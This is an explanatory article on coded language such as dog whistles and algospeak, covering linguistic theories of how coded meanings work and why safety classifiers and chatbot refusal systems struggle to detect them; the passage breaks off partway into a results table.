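# Coded Language and Audience-Dependent Harm in Content Moderation and AI Refusals

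## What coded harm is, and what a safety classifier does

Coded language is speech, writing or imagery that means one thing to a general audience and another to people with certain background knowledge. Social media companies must decide whether to leave it up, and chatbot makers must decide whether their systems should answer requests that contain it. Both rely on software that scores content for harm, but the harm of coded language can depend on who is reading, and the software usually has to give one result for everyone.

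*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment", which closely follows a line from a 2019 speech by the US senator Josh Hawley. Many readers take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly and hear a complaint about well-travelled elites, while a smaller number take it to mean Jewish and hear an attack on Jews. The ambiguity protects a speaker who meant the attack, because they can say they meant only worldly people, and a speaker who really did mean that would say the same.

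"Cosmopolitan", used this way, is a dog whistle, an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hostile, meaning for a smaller group. People who know the code are the in-group and understand the coded meaning, while the out-group understands only the literal one. Linguists and philosophers have competing theories of how one message carries both meanings. The in-group includes anyone who knows the code, whether or not they sympathise with the message. For example, it includes a Jewish reader who recognises the coded meaning and may be frightened by it.

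Audience-dependent harm happens only to, or through, readers with particular background knowledge. A reader who knows the code may be frightened by the post. The post can also cause harm through such a reader when a sympathiser takes encouragement from it and then mistreats people who never saw it.

### Whom a code shuts out

A dog whistle has a coded meaning that an in-group understands and other people miss. Political speakers have traditionally used dog whistles to win the in-group's support without a backlash from everyone else. Online, dog whistles also get past automated moderation. Not every dog whistle is hateful. Mendelsohn and colleagues mention "wonder-working power", a phrase that quietly identifies a speaker as an evangelical Christian.

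Algospeak refers to substitute words, spellings or emoji, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex", that people use because they believe software penalises the plain word. They want other readers to understand the substitute without the algorithm detecting it. Their belief may well be wrong. YouTube, Meta and TikTok all told BBC News that they do not suppress posts over forbidden words, although its article *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) also lists several occasions on which platforms quietly held content back. In August 2025, during protests against immigration raids in the United States, thousands of users posted about a non-existent "music festival" in Los Angeles because they believed platforms were hiding news of the protests. The linguist Adam Aleksic saw no evidence that they were. People engaged with the videos because they enjoyed being in on the code,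 and the videos' popularity then persuaded others that the censorship was real.

Algospeak can also confuse human readers by accident. After TikTok took down several of his videos about Jeffrey Epstein, the comedian Alex Pearlman began calling Epstein "the Island Man", and he told BBC News that much of the audience would not know whom he meant. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that some users exclude people deliberately, by disguising words so that only certain other users can understand them. This use of algospeak resembles a dog whistle, though often without any hostility.

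In-group slang can exclude outsiders without anyone intending it, simply because they don't keep up with how the group talks. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropology professor at the University of Illinois, gave an example to the university's editor Diana Yates in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*. TikTok users had written "le$bean" for "lesbian", a piece of algospeak meant to get past the filters. The app's text-to-speech voice read it as "le dollar bean", a lesbian couple posted the result, and the phrase became popular among lesbian users as in-group slang for themselves. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostility, are a harder case because the same word from an outsider may be abuse.

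A meme is an image, phrase or format that people copy and alter. Its meaning depends on earlier versions, so a viewer who hasn't seen them may not understand it. Usually the viewer just misses a joke, but the missed meaning can also be harmful. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes communities that promote eating disorders through images and sounds that members understand easily and outsiders do not. Innocuous material can take on the same harmful association after a cultural event, even if the material itself hasn't changed.

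Hiding a meaning from part of the audience is also an old defence against censors. The nineteenth-century satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin, who wrote under tsarist censorship, called it Aesopian language, after the Greek teller of animal fables. The text looks innocent to the censor, but informed readers recognise its political meaning. The Spectator's *Mind your language* cites the novel *Quo Vadis* (1896), by the Polish writer Henryk Sienkiewicz. On one reading, Nero's Rome stands for Russia, which then ruled much of Poland, and the Christian martyrs stand for Poles. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that people under authoritarian governments still use codes, and that marginalised groups may use them for their own safety. They ask researchers who build detection models to reduce the risk that the models expose these people. Finding a hidden meaning therefore does not, by itself, show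 that a post is harmful.

### From a post to an action

A safety classifier is a model that scores content for a kind of harm. Its makers start with a written policy and a large set of examples, which people called annotators label as harmful or harmless under the policy. Annotators often disagree, and researchers report their level of agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Training then adjusts the model until its scores follow the labels, and the model can then score posts that nobody has labelled. The labels reflect how annotators understood the examples at the time, and later changes in language or its use that make the classifier less accurate are called drift.

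Perspective API, a widely used scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives each text a number between 0 and 1. (Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the service's closure for December 31, 2026.) The number estimates the probability that a reader would perceive the text as toxic, so 0.8 means roughly that eight readers in ten would object. It does not measure how bad the text is. If only one reader in fifty recognises a certain dog whistle, a perfectly accurate score for a vicious post that uses it would be about 0.02, well below the score for a common insult.

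A classifier's score affects a post only if the platform attaches an action to it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two separate systems. An AI model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a second system determines whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to human reviewers. The reviewers' decisions become training data. The simplest way to connect the two systems is a threshold, a score above which the platform takes a particular action. A platform can have several thresholds. It might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.8 and 0.95 to a reviewer, limit the reach of those between 0.6 and 0.8, and leave the rest alone.

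Setting the thresholds is a policy choice, and companies do change them. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would require much higher confidence from its filters before removing content. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation* reproduces his statement, in which he called the change a trade-off because Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent people's posts.

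Meta reports that its technology can find the same item millions of times, but is less reliable when a small difference changes the meaning. In Meta's example, a screenshot of a misleading public health image should be treated the same way as the original, but a nearly identical version with two words changed is accurate and should stay up. Coded language is even harder to moderate because its meaning can change when the content doesn't.

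Newer systems may narrow the gap. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta's more advanced AI systems can understand fast-changing and regional code words, emoji meanings and slang, and cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. People still make the most complex and consequential decisions. The claim about code words is plausible for current models, but the results given alongside it don't measure how well the systems read coded language. They concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and the one worked example is a fake shop that used a real company's logo.

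### How a chatbot's refusal differs

A refusal system is whatever makes a chatbot decline a request. It can be the chatbot's own training, a separate classifier on inputs and outputs, or both. Moderation deals with what one person has written for others to read, while a refusal system has to judge both a request and the answer the chatbot would give.

Assessing a user's message and assessing an assistant's reply are different tasks, as Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard*, which introduced a classifier for chatbots built at Meta. Existing moderation tools did not distinguish between the risk from the user and the risk from the assistant, and each enforced one fixed policy. In the paper's example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives a harmful answer by suggesting stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard therefore takes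 in a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess one side of it. It first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as the score. Operators can change the policy by rewriting the list.

Inan and colleagues used 13,997 labelled pairs of prompts and responses, and only 1,750 of the prompts fell under violence and hate. A set of that size probably covered few codes. Such a classifier's ability to detect them presumably comes mostly from the underlying language model, which had already learned from a vast amount of text.

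A platform can also learn about a post's audience from who follows the account, how people reply and who has reported the post. A chatbot usually answers one user, whom it cannot see, and often has little to go on beyond that user's words. A moderator, a worried parent and someone who hopes to use an antisemitic code might all type the same question about what it means. When a chatbot declines a harmless request, the error is called an over-refusal.

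Some chatbots can now respond to a risky request with something between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) presents a training method, used for OpenAI's GPT-5, that penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. This shifts the judgement from the user's intent to the effects of the answer. On requests that could serve good or bad ends, GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than the earlier model o3. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes such methods as part of a wider move from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. For coded language, this solves perhaps half the problem. A chatbot can explain a dog whistle without first guessing why the user wants to know. But if it writes a slogan or caption on request, judging whether the text is harmful still requires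 recognising any code in it.

### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is harmless content that the system flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it misses. Suppose that 1,000 posts contain a word with a coded meaning, and that 100 of them use it with hostility. A classifier flags 150 posts, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, coded use | 60 | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
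| Harmless, literal use | 90 (false positives) | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 60 of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. F1 combines them into one score from 0 to 1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.48. Accuracy would mislead because a classifier that flagged nothing would still be right about 900 of 1,000 posts. The table's imbalance between benign and harmful posts is realistic. Mendelsohn and colleagues caution that most of the terms in their glossary of dog whistles, including "bankers", have benign literal meanings that may be more common than the coded ones.

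Raising the threshold until the classifier flags only 50 posts, 40 of them hostile, doubles precision to 80%, lowers recall to 40%, and raises F1 slightly to 0.53. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed threat is compared with a deleted joke, which F1 doesn't take into account.

Published figures need the same care. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced in a quarter. The two figures are compatible because the first divides mistakes by enforcement actions, while the second divides them by hundreds of billions of posts, most of which no one would think of removing. An error rate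 of 0.1% would still mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

Neither figure covers what the system missed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers estimate precision by relabelling a sample of the content the company has acted on. To estimate recall, the company would also need to sample the content it hasn't acted on and have reviewers who could recognise the harm in it. Out-group reviewers would see leaving a dog whistle up as correct and removing one as a false positive.

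A safety classifier scores a post from its content and whatever context comes with it, but the harm also depends on what each reader knows. The same sentence can puzzle one person and threaten another. Developers can train the classifier to predict the reaction of a typical reader, the best-informed reader, or a member of the group under attack. These choices will often produce different scores, and the post itself doesn't determine which one to use.

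## How one message carries two meanings

Some linguists and philosophers think the second meaning of a dog whistle comes from what the phrase reveals about the speaker, while others think it comes from what listeners already believe or feel. The disagreement matters in practice because a classifier that reads only the words of a post lacks information about the speaker on the first theory and about the audience on the second.

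### A signal about the speaker

In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush used an identifying, or Type I, dog whistle when he said "wonder-working power", an evangelical code phrase from a hymn. According to the linguists Henderson and McCready in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, the only hidden message was about Bush himself, and what he said about the American people meant the same thing to every listener.

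In an enriching dog whistle, or Type II, the content changes as well. In 2014 the congressman Paul Ryan complained on the radio of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular". Some listeners heard a remark about cities, while others heard a claim about African American neighbourhoods. On Henderson and McCready's theory, listeners who reach the second meaning first judge what sort of person is talking (the speaker's persona) and then use that judgement to decide what "inner cities" refers to.

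The theory also explains why a speaker would bother with a code. Slightly rearranged, Henderson and McCready's formula for the social value of a message m to a speaker addressing one listener is:

U(m) = Σₚ P(p | m) × [1 + s(p) + l(p)]

Here P(p | m) is the probability that the listener assigns to persona p after hearing the message, s(p) is how much the speaker likes having that persona, and l(p) is how much the listener likes it. In an example with only the evangelical persona, the speaker values it at 1, a religious listener at 1 and a secular listener at −5. An open declaration of faith makes both listeners certain of the persona, so it scores 3 with the religious listener and −3 with the secular one, for a total of 0. If the hymn phrase convinces the religious listener with probability 0.8 and the secular one with probability 0.05, it scores 2.4 − 0.15, or 2.25. A good dog whistle therefore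 reaches most of its intended listeners and few others. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* treats these two properties as sensitivity and specificity, as doctors do for diagnostic tests.

The political scientist Bethany Albertson tested how listeners respond to religious appeals of this kind. According to Henderson and McCready's summary of her 2015 results, evangelicals were more likely than non-religious listeners to recognise the phrase, to identify the speaker as a religious conservative, and to approve of the religious rhetoric. These results support the first step of the theory, from phrase to persona, but they don't test the second, because this phrase doesn't alter the content.

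A classifier given only Ryan's sentence lacks the information this theory relies on most, which is who said it. Its output has to average over everyone who might have written those words, from a housing researcher to a white nationalist. The account's earlier posts would help. Identifying dog whistles, which signal the speaker's group, raise a different problem for a hate speech policy because the sentence may contain no hostile claim on either reading. If a white supremacist signs off with a symbol that only other white supremacists know, the harm comes from those readers learning that one of them is there.

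### Codes that work unnoticed

In Henderson and McCready's account, listeners either catch the code or miss it. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018) that some of the most powerful dog whistles influence people who don't realize they are hearing one.

Saul calls a dog whistle overt when the speaker intends a private message for part of the audience and conceals it from the rest. Bush, for example, said he opposed the Dred Scott decision of 1857, in which the Supreme Court held that no black person could be a US citizen. This baffled many viewers, who assumed that everybody opposed the decision. But opponents of abortion often discuss it alongside Roe v. Wade, so they could infer that Bush wanted Roe overturned.

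A covert dog whistle influences people without their awareness, rather than giving them a secret message to decode. Saul's main example is an advertisement from George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign about Willie Horton, a prisoner who attacked a couple while on temporary release under a programme in Massachusetts, where Bush's opponent Michael Dukakis was governor. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was black. By then most white voters did not want to think of themselves as racist and would have rejected an openly racist appeal. Saul argues that the advertisement made their existing racial attitudes affect their vote without their noticing. She compares this to deception, which also fails once the audience recognises what the speaker is trying to do. *Dogwhistles and Figleaves* uses her later terms for overt and covert dog whistles,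 "overt code" and "covert effect", which are easier to keep apart.

People can also spread either kind unintentionally. The Horton advertisement first ran briefly in a small area, and news programmes then replayed it repeatedly in reports about crime and negative campaigning. Saul calls these repetitions amplifier dog whistles. She doesn't hold the reporters responsible for the original advertisement, but she thinks people who repeat a code are responsible for the effects of their own speech.

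A moderation system receives the same video whether the campaign or the newsroom posts the advertisement. A rule against deliberately stirring up racial hostility would cover only the campaign's post, while a rule about effects would cover both. The rule about effects might not cover a report that called the advertisement racist, because naming the racial appeal seems to weaken it. Covert dog whistles also fit poorly into the distinction between in-group and out-group, because the voters who respond to them don't know a code, and the people most likely to recognise them may be their critics.

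### What coded appeals do to listeners

The case for covert dog whistles depends on showing that the effect exists, and opinion polls can't do that. Dukakis fell behind while the Horton story was in the news and began to recover after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist, but other events in the campaign could have caused both changes. Saul puts more weight on the political scientist Tali Mendelberg's analysis. Greater exposure to the advertisement made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush, although it did not make voters more resentful. The link between resentment and support for Bush began to weaken after Jackson spoke.

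Experiments can isolate the effect of a single phrase. Hurwitz and Peffley (2005), whose study Saul describes, asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes. For a randomly chosen half, the question said "violent inner city criminals" instead. In the plain version, people's racial attitudes were unrelated to their answers. With "inner city" added, people who held negative stereotypes of black people and thought the justice system fair leaned towards prisons, and people with the opposite views leaned away from them.

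Ismail White's 2007 experiment, which the philosopher Justin Khoo describes in *Code words in political discourse* (2017), compared a coded phrase with an explicit mention of race. Participants rated how well "hardworking", "intelligent" and "lazy" described black and white people, then read an invented news story in which a Democratic congressman defended food stamps. Depending on the group, he said the programme helped "African American", "inner city", "poor" or "American" families. Among white participants, prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version. In that version, the most resentful were less than half as supportive of more spending as the least resentful, with other factors held constant. Prejudiced participants were more likely to oppose food stamps for "inner city" families than for "African American" ones.

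Valentino and colleagues (2002), also described by Saul, tested versions of a mock advertisement for George W. Bush that had the same words but different pictures. The words attacked Democrats for wasteful spending. One version had neutral images, such as medical files and the Statue of Liberty, and others showed black families receiving help. Racial resentment had little effect on which candidate people preferred unless they had seen one of the political advertisements. The neutral version strengthened the link between resentment and candidate preference as much as a version that contrasted black and white families, but less than one that showed only black families benefiting. The link disappeared when the images contradicted the stereotype, for example by showing a black family during a line about hard-working Americans.

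Together these studies make a good case that a few ordinary words can change which attitudes people draw on when they form an opinion. An average can hide that effect, since overall support for prisons may barely change if "inner city" raises it among some people and lowers it among others.

The findings are also narrow, covering only Americans' stated opinions on welfare, crime and candidates in studies published between 2001 and 2007, when open racism probably did politicians more harm. Saul had once expected white voters to reject an explicitly racist dog whistle, but after Donald Trump's rise she was no longer convinced. The experiments also did not measure fear among the people under attack or what sympathisers went on to do, the harms that concern moderators most.

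### Inference without a code

Khoo accepts the experimental results but doesn't think that "inner city" has a hidden meaning at all. On his account listeners combine an ordinary statement with something they already believe:

- Statement: the food stamp programme will mainly benefit inner-city Americans.
- Existing belief: the inner city consists mostly of poor African Americans.
- Inference: the programme will mainly benefit poor African Americans.

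The speaker need not intend the inference or even know about the stereotype, and the listener need not notice drawing it.

Khoo's main argument relies on a test for contradiction. "John stopped smoking. He never smoked at all" contradicts itself, because "stopped" carries the information that John used to smoke. If "inner city" carried information about race in a similar way, then "food stamp programs help many inner city families, most of whom are white" should also contradict itself. It may sound false, but it isn't contradictory.

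The argument is aimed partly at the philosopher Jason Stanley, who holds that after enough repetition in the media, a word such as "welfare" comes to carry a racist message in every use. Saul also rejects that view. She imagines a black speaker telling a left-wing black audience that his mother was on welfare while she took the engineering degree that lifted the family out of poverty. This sentence is unlikely to make anyone think less of black people. On Stanley's theory, a keyword filter would be right to flag every use of the word, but if Saul and Khoo are right, it would be wrong whenever the sentence or the audience gave the word a different effect.

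Khoo acknowledges a difficulty for his own theory. If the effect of "inner city" comes from people's beliefs about inner cities, then "densely populated, high crime, urban areas" should have much the same effect, and nobody knows whether it does. He suggests that people may hold a belief when they think of a place under one description but not under another. A rival explanation is that "inner city" triggers an association with race without any inference. Researchers could test this by flashing the phrase on a screen too briefly for anyone to read it. Researchers have already found that subliminally flashing "RATS" during an advertisement worsened people's opinion of the candidate under attack. Khoo regards the choice between inference and association as open.

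Khoo's theory is compatible with much of Henderson and McCready's. He notes that the belief a listener draws on can be about the words themselves, such as a belief that only evangelicals say "wonder-working power". *Dogwhistles as Inferences in Interaction* (Breitholtz and Cooper, 2021) combines the two approaches.

If Khoo is right, no list of code words can be complete. Any word can have a coded effect once enough people hold a stereotype about the thing it names, and if the word is banned, readers may just draw the same inference from a synonym. To detect the effect, a system would need to know the stereotype rather than a secret meaning of the word, and most common stereotypes probably appear many times in a language model's training text. But the model can't tell from a post how many of the post's readers believe the stereotype.

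### Plausible deniability

Congresswoman Barbara Lee called Ryan's radio remark "a thinly veiled racial attack". Ryan answered that it had nothing to do with race and that he meant family breakdown and poverty, including rural poverty, although he had singled out inner cities. Theorists use the term plausible deniability for the protection a speaker gets from being able to give an answer like this.

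Khoo's theory explains this simply. The Philosophers' Magazine uses the example "John went outside without an umbrella". A listener who believes that anyone out in the rain without an umbrella gets wet will conclude that John got wet. The speaker never endorsed that belief and can deny the conclusion without contradicting themselves.

Listeners get the same protection. Someone who opposes food stamps because of who receives them can say, and may sincerely believe, that the objection is economic. Khoo thinks "inner city" had a stronger effect than "African American" in White's experiment because the explicit wording left prejudiced readers without a comfortable alternative reason.

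*Linguistic Plausible Deniability* (Fus-Holmedal, 2025) finds the same deniability in other manipulative speech, including racial figleaves, phrases such as "I'm not racist but" that a speaker attaches to a racist remark. Figleaves should be easier for a classifier to catch than coded language, because the racist remark is usually explicit.

A speaker can have more deniability with one audience than with another. *Non-Epistemic Deniability* explains that theorists usually define deniability by what the relevant people know or find plausible, though the paper goes on to challenge that definition. On the usual definition, someone who writes "cosmopolitan" to mean Jewish may have no deniability among Jewish readers but plenty with a content reviewer who doesn't know the code.

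### Adding up the harm

A short calculation can combine these ideas. The probability that a reader assigns to the coded meaning depends on the message and on the reader's beliefs about who is speaking. To keep it simple, suppose that antisemitic accounts always use "cosmopolitan" in the coded sense and that other accounts never do. For a reader who knows the code, Bayes' rule gives:

P(coded | m) = P(A) × P(m | A) ÷ [P(A) × P(m | A) + P(B) × P(m | B)]

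Suppose a reader thinks that 10% of accounts posting about globalisation are antisemitic, that those accounts use "cosmopolitan" in 20% of such posts, and that other accounts use it in 2%. When a post uses the word, the probability that it has the coded meaning is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.018), or about 0.53. If the account's earlier posts have already raised the reader's suspicion from 10% to 50%, the probability is 0.91. If the account belongs to a travel writer and the reader sees only a 0.5% chance that it is antisemitic, the probability is 0.05.

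The total harm of a post is then the sum, over kinds of reader, of their number times the harm to or through each:

H(m) = Σₖ nₖ × hₖ

For readers who know the code, h is the probability of a coded reading times the harm that follows from one. Here is an invented case with 10,000 readers and arbitrary units of harm:

| Kind of reader | Number | Probability of coded reading | Harm if read as coded | Total |
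|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the code | 9,700 | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| Jewish, knows the code | 200 | 0.53 | 4 | 424 |
| Sympathiser, knows the code | 100 | 0.53 | 10 | 530 |
| All | 10,000 | | | 954 |

A crude insult that bothered all 10,000 readers by 0.1 units each would do 1,000 units of harm, about as much as the coded post, but a score like Perspective API's would be far higher for the insult. The coded post would do far more harm on a forum where 4,000 of the 10,000 readers were sympathisers whose suspicion of the account was already at 50%. The harm through those sympathisers alone would be 36,400 units, though it could be lower because regulars on such a forum may need little further encouragement.

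The zero in the first row is the least certain number in the table. Saul's covert dog whistles affect people who don't recognise them, and on Khoo's theory a widespread stereotype is enough to produce the effect. If the post caused just 0.05 units of harm through each of the 9,700 readers who don't know the code, the total would rise by 485, or about half. Small effects on a large, unaware audience can therefore matter as much as large effects on a few informed readers, and they are harder for moderators to detect because nobody reports them.

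A platform could estimate the number of readers and perhaps the probability of a coded reading. Estimates of the harm per reader are much more speculative, especially when they include what a sympathiser might do later. The formula is more useful for showing which assumptions a decision depends on than for producing a number to act on.

### Who decides that a phrase is coded

These calculations start from a phrase that somebody has already identified as coded. Occasionally insiders provide the evidence. Saul quotes the Republican strategist Lee Atwater, who explained that by 1968 open racial slurs had begun to backfire, so politicians talked about "forced busing, states' rights and all that stuff" instead. Even Atwater hedged about how much race had to do with later talk of tax cuts. The "Operation Google" words, which white supremacists on the forum 4chan invented to replace slurs, are also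 almost certainly coded.

The evidence for most phrases is weaker. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English-language dog whistles, mostly from the United States, with over 1,000 variant forms. They drew on academic work, media coverage, blogs and volunteer-edited wikis, particularly three RationalWiki pages. Each entry has an explanation from a linked source and at least one real example with its context. Antisemitic, transphobic and racist dog whistles have more than 70 entries each.

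The taxonomy sorts entries by register, persona and type. Register separates phrases that a mainstream politician might use, such as "family values", from those that began online. The types build on Henderson and McCready's. Type I covers symbols, names that group members use for themselves, and references that require knowledge of the group's culture. Type II entries either name a concept, as the policy slogan "law and order" does, or stand in for a group. A stand-in may rely on a stereotype, as "cosmopolitan" does, or have an arbitrary or phonetic link to the group's name. It may also be a "bogeyman", a person or institution that represents the whole group, as the financier George Soros does in antisemitic talk.

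An arbitrary substitute is hard for a classifier to guess, but it has few innocent uses in its coded setting. A stereotype-based phrase is easier to work out and much easier to flag by mistake. The glossary alone can't be used to distinguish coded uses from literal ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues searched a century of congressional speeches for its racial entries and found that their use rose from the civil rights era to the 1990s and has stayed high since. The trend agrees with historians' accounts, but the search counted literal and coded uses alike. Some entries also began as ordinary words among the people they now target. "Goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person, is in the glossary because antisemites adopted it as a signal.

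Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge that they are outsiders to nearly all the groups whose codes they list, and that they regard many of those groups as adversaries. Insiders could confirm or correct the entries but have little reason to, since doing so would expose the code. Many entries therefore rest on what critics say a phrase means. Critics may well be right, and the targets of a code often have good reason to learn it. But a critic's explanation is a different kind of evidence from an experiment on listeners or a strategist's admission, and the glossary's yes-or-no format gives a phrase the same status whichever kind supports it.

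Applying a definition of coded language still takes judgement. *Deconstructing racial code words* (Pfeiffer and Hu, 2024) requires, among other things, that a racial code word refer indirectly to a racial or ethnic group, so someone has to decide what the word refers to. The sociologist Barry Hindess complained that some definitions of "dog whistle" build in the researcher's disapproval, and that without it little separates dog whistles from other coded messages. The philosopher Carlos Santana accepts that values play a part and would limit the term to double meanings that cause certain social harms. That is reasonable for moderators, who care about harm anyway, but people who disagree about whether a phrase causes those harms will also disagree about whether it is a dog whistle.

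The glossary lists "sex-based rights", for example, as transphobic and gives its coded meaning as "Trans people threaten cis women's rights", where "cis" means not transgender. The explanation comes from a Medium post by David Allsopp, who argues that such rights, taken literally, can't exist in a country with equality law, and that the phrase, like "family values", is a wholesome slogan that covers bigotry. The glossary's example is a 2020 tweet in which the novelist J.K. Rowling accused supposed leftists of demanding that women "give up our hard-won sex-based rights".

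In her tweet, Rowling treats these rights as real and under threat. Used literally, the phrase means protections that women have because of their sex, such as women-only refuges. British equality law does allow some services to admit only one sex, so the phrase can refer to real protections, and Allsopp's legal argument doesn't show that a speaker must mean something else. Some people may still use the phrase to express a hostility they would rather not state, and a transgender reader who has often met it alongside abuse has reason to expect more of it. But Rowling does little to conceal her position in the tweet. Much of the dispute is about whether that position is bigoted, and research on hidden meanings can't settle that.

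The slogan "from the river to the sea" divides people in a similar way. US congresswoman Rashida Tlaib calls it an aspiration to freedom and peaceful coexistence, while her colleague Pat Fallon hears a thinly veiled call for genocide. On Khoo's theory, both could be sincere. Tlaib's account of what she means and Fallon's account of what he infers can both be accurate, because neither the speaker's intention nor the literal meaning determines what a listener will conclude.

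A disagreement like this could easily disappear when a glossary is used as training data. A developer who labelled every post containing "sex-based rights" according to its glossary entry would apply Allsopp's interpretation to everyone who uses the phrase, including people who mean it literally.

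## Recognising coded text

"Soy" usually refers to the bean, but on parts of the internet it is an insult for liberal men the speaker considers effeminate. A system that moderates posts containing the word has to identify it as a possible insult, determine whether the writer is using that meaning, and assess whether the post is harmful. It can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next. For example, if a man complains that strangers keep calling him "soy", a system might correctly detect the coded meaning but wrongly treat his post as an attack.

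Published tests often combine the three tasks in a single score. Language models now explain many well-known codes correctly, and the better ones can usually separate coded from literal uses once they are told what the code means. They make more mistakes when judging harm, especially when a post quotes someone else's hostility or makes a hostile argument in ordinary words.

### Knowing that a term has a coded meaning

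In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, what the terms in their glossary meant. They tried 480 terms and variants with 12 prompts each, and Mendelsohn checked all 5,760 answers by hand. Some prompts began with a definition of a dog whistle. Some also contained a cue, the word "secretly", as in "'cosmopolitan' secretly means". GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in these shares of its answers:

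| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Without a definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

For 80.3% of the dog whistles, at least one prompt produced the right meaning. GPT-3 had evidently learned something about most of the glossary but seldom used it without a hint. A moderation prompt to judge only whether a post is hateful gives no hint that a word may have a second meaning.

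Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles. It produced 153 of the glossary's 340 entries, including 69.4% of the formal terms that a politician might use but only 12.9% of the terms that began online. The only symbol or emoji it produced from the glossary was the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names. Training data probably explains much of this. Journalists write about politicians' code words, and GPT-3 may have memorised their explanations, while fewer people explain forum slang. GPT-3 did worst on transphobic terms, perhaps because many are recent and appear as emoji in profile names rather than in posts.

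The glossary also came from public sources, so the test can't measure what a model knows about codes that nobody has written up. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) introduced a benchmark for the separate problem of finding those codes.

In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Doctoral researchers in sociology then reviewed 3,050 candidate words from each forum and marked those that would make them suspect the speaker belonged to it. They marked 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront.

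Meta's Llama 3.3 was the best model at repeating this exercise, with an F1 of 0.80 for Incels and 0.64 for Stormfront. Incels slang may be easier because users build much of it from the same few parts. A reader who knows that "-maxx" means improving something can work out "healthmaxx" without having seen it before.

Llama 3.3 defined the words much more accurately when it had context. Given only the word and a general definition of in-group language, it defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. With ten posts that used the word, and instructions that named the forum and its ideology, it defined 90.3% correctly. A model therefore doesn't need to have memorised a code if it is given examples of how people use it. A platform can easily retrieve ten posts containing an unfamiliar word, but a classifier that receives one post at a time doesn't have those examples. Mistakes can also be serious,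 as when Llama 3.3 translated "roping", the forum's word for suicide, as forming romantic relationships.

Young people's slang poses a similar problem without an extremist forum to search. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, collected 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, people born from 2010 onwards. (Mehta was at a middle school in California.) They compared 24 people aged 11 to 14 with 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models. The scores cover the basic meaning of an expression, how its meaning changes between games, social media and video platforms, and whether it can be harmful:

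| | Meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

"Let him cook", for instance, can be sincere praise for a skilled player or mockery of one who is about to lose. Parents and moderators often knew roughly what such phrases meant but missed how the phrases could hurt someone.

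The young people did better partly because Mehta and Giunchiglia graded the models against interpretations that the young people had validated. The tasks also differed somewhat. The young people explained expressions in their own words with the help of screenshots, the adults filled in questionnaires, and the models answered general questions about each expression without being given a real conversation. The comparison between moderators and models is still useful because platforms often send uncertain posts to human reviewers. These moderators recognised possible harm no more often than GPT-4 did, and less often than Claude. All four models are now old, and newer ones have probably been trained on much more of this slang, while moderators learn it only if somebody teaches them.

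### Deciding whether this use is the coded one

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tested models on 100 short texts. Half contained a coded dog whistle. Another 25 used a dog whistle term innocently, and the last 25 contained no such term. The models had to decide whether a dog whistle was present, pick it out and define it. So did 62 crowdworkers, the sort of people who often label training data. These are the F1 scores for the crowdworkers and the two best models, which had a few worked examples in their prompts:

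| | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
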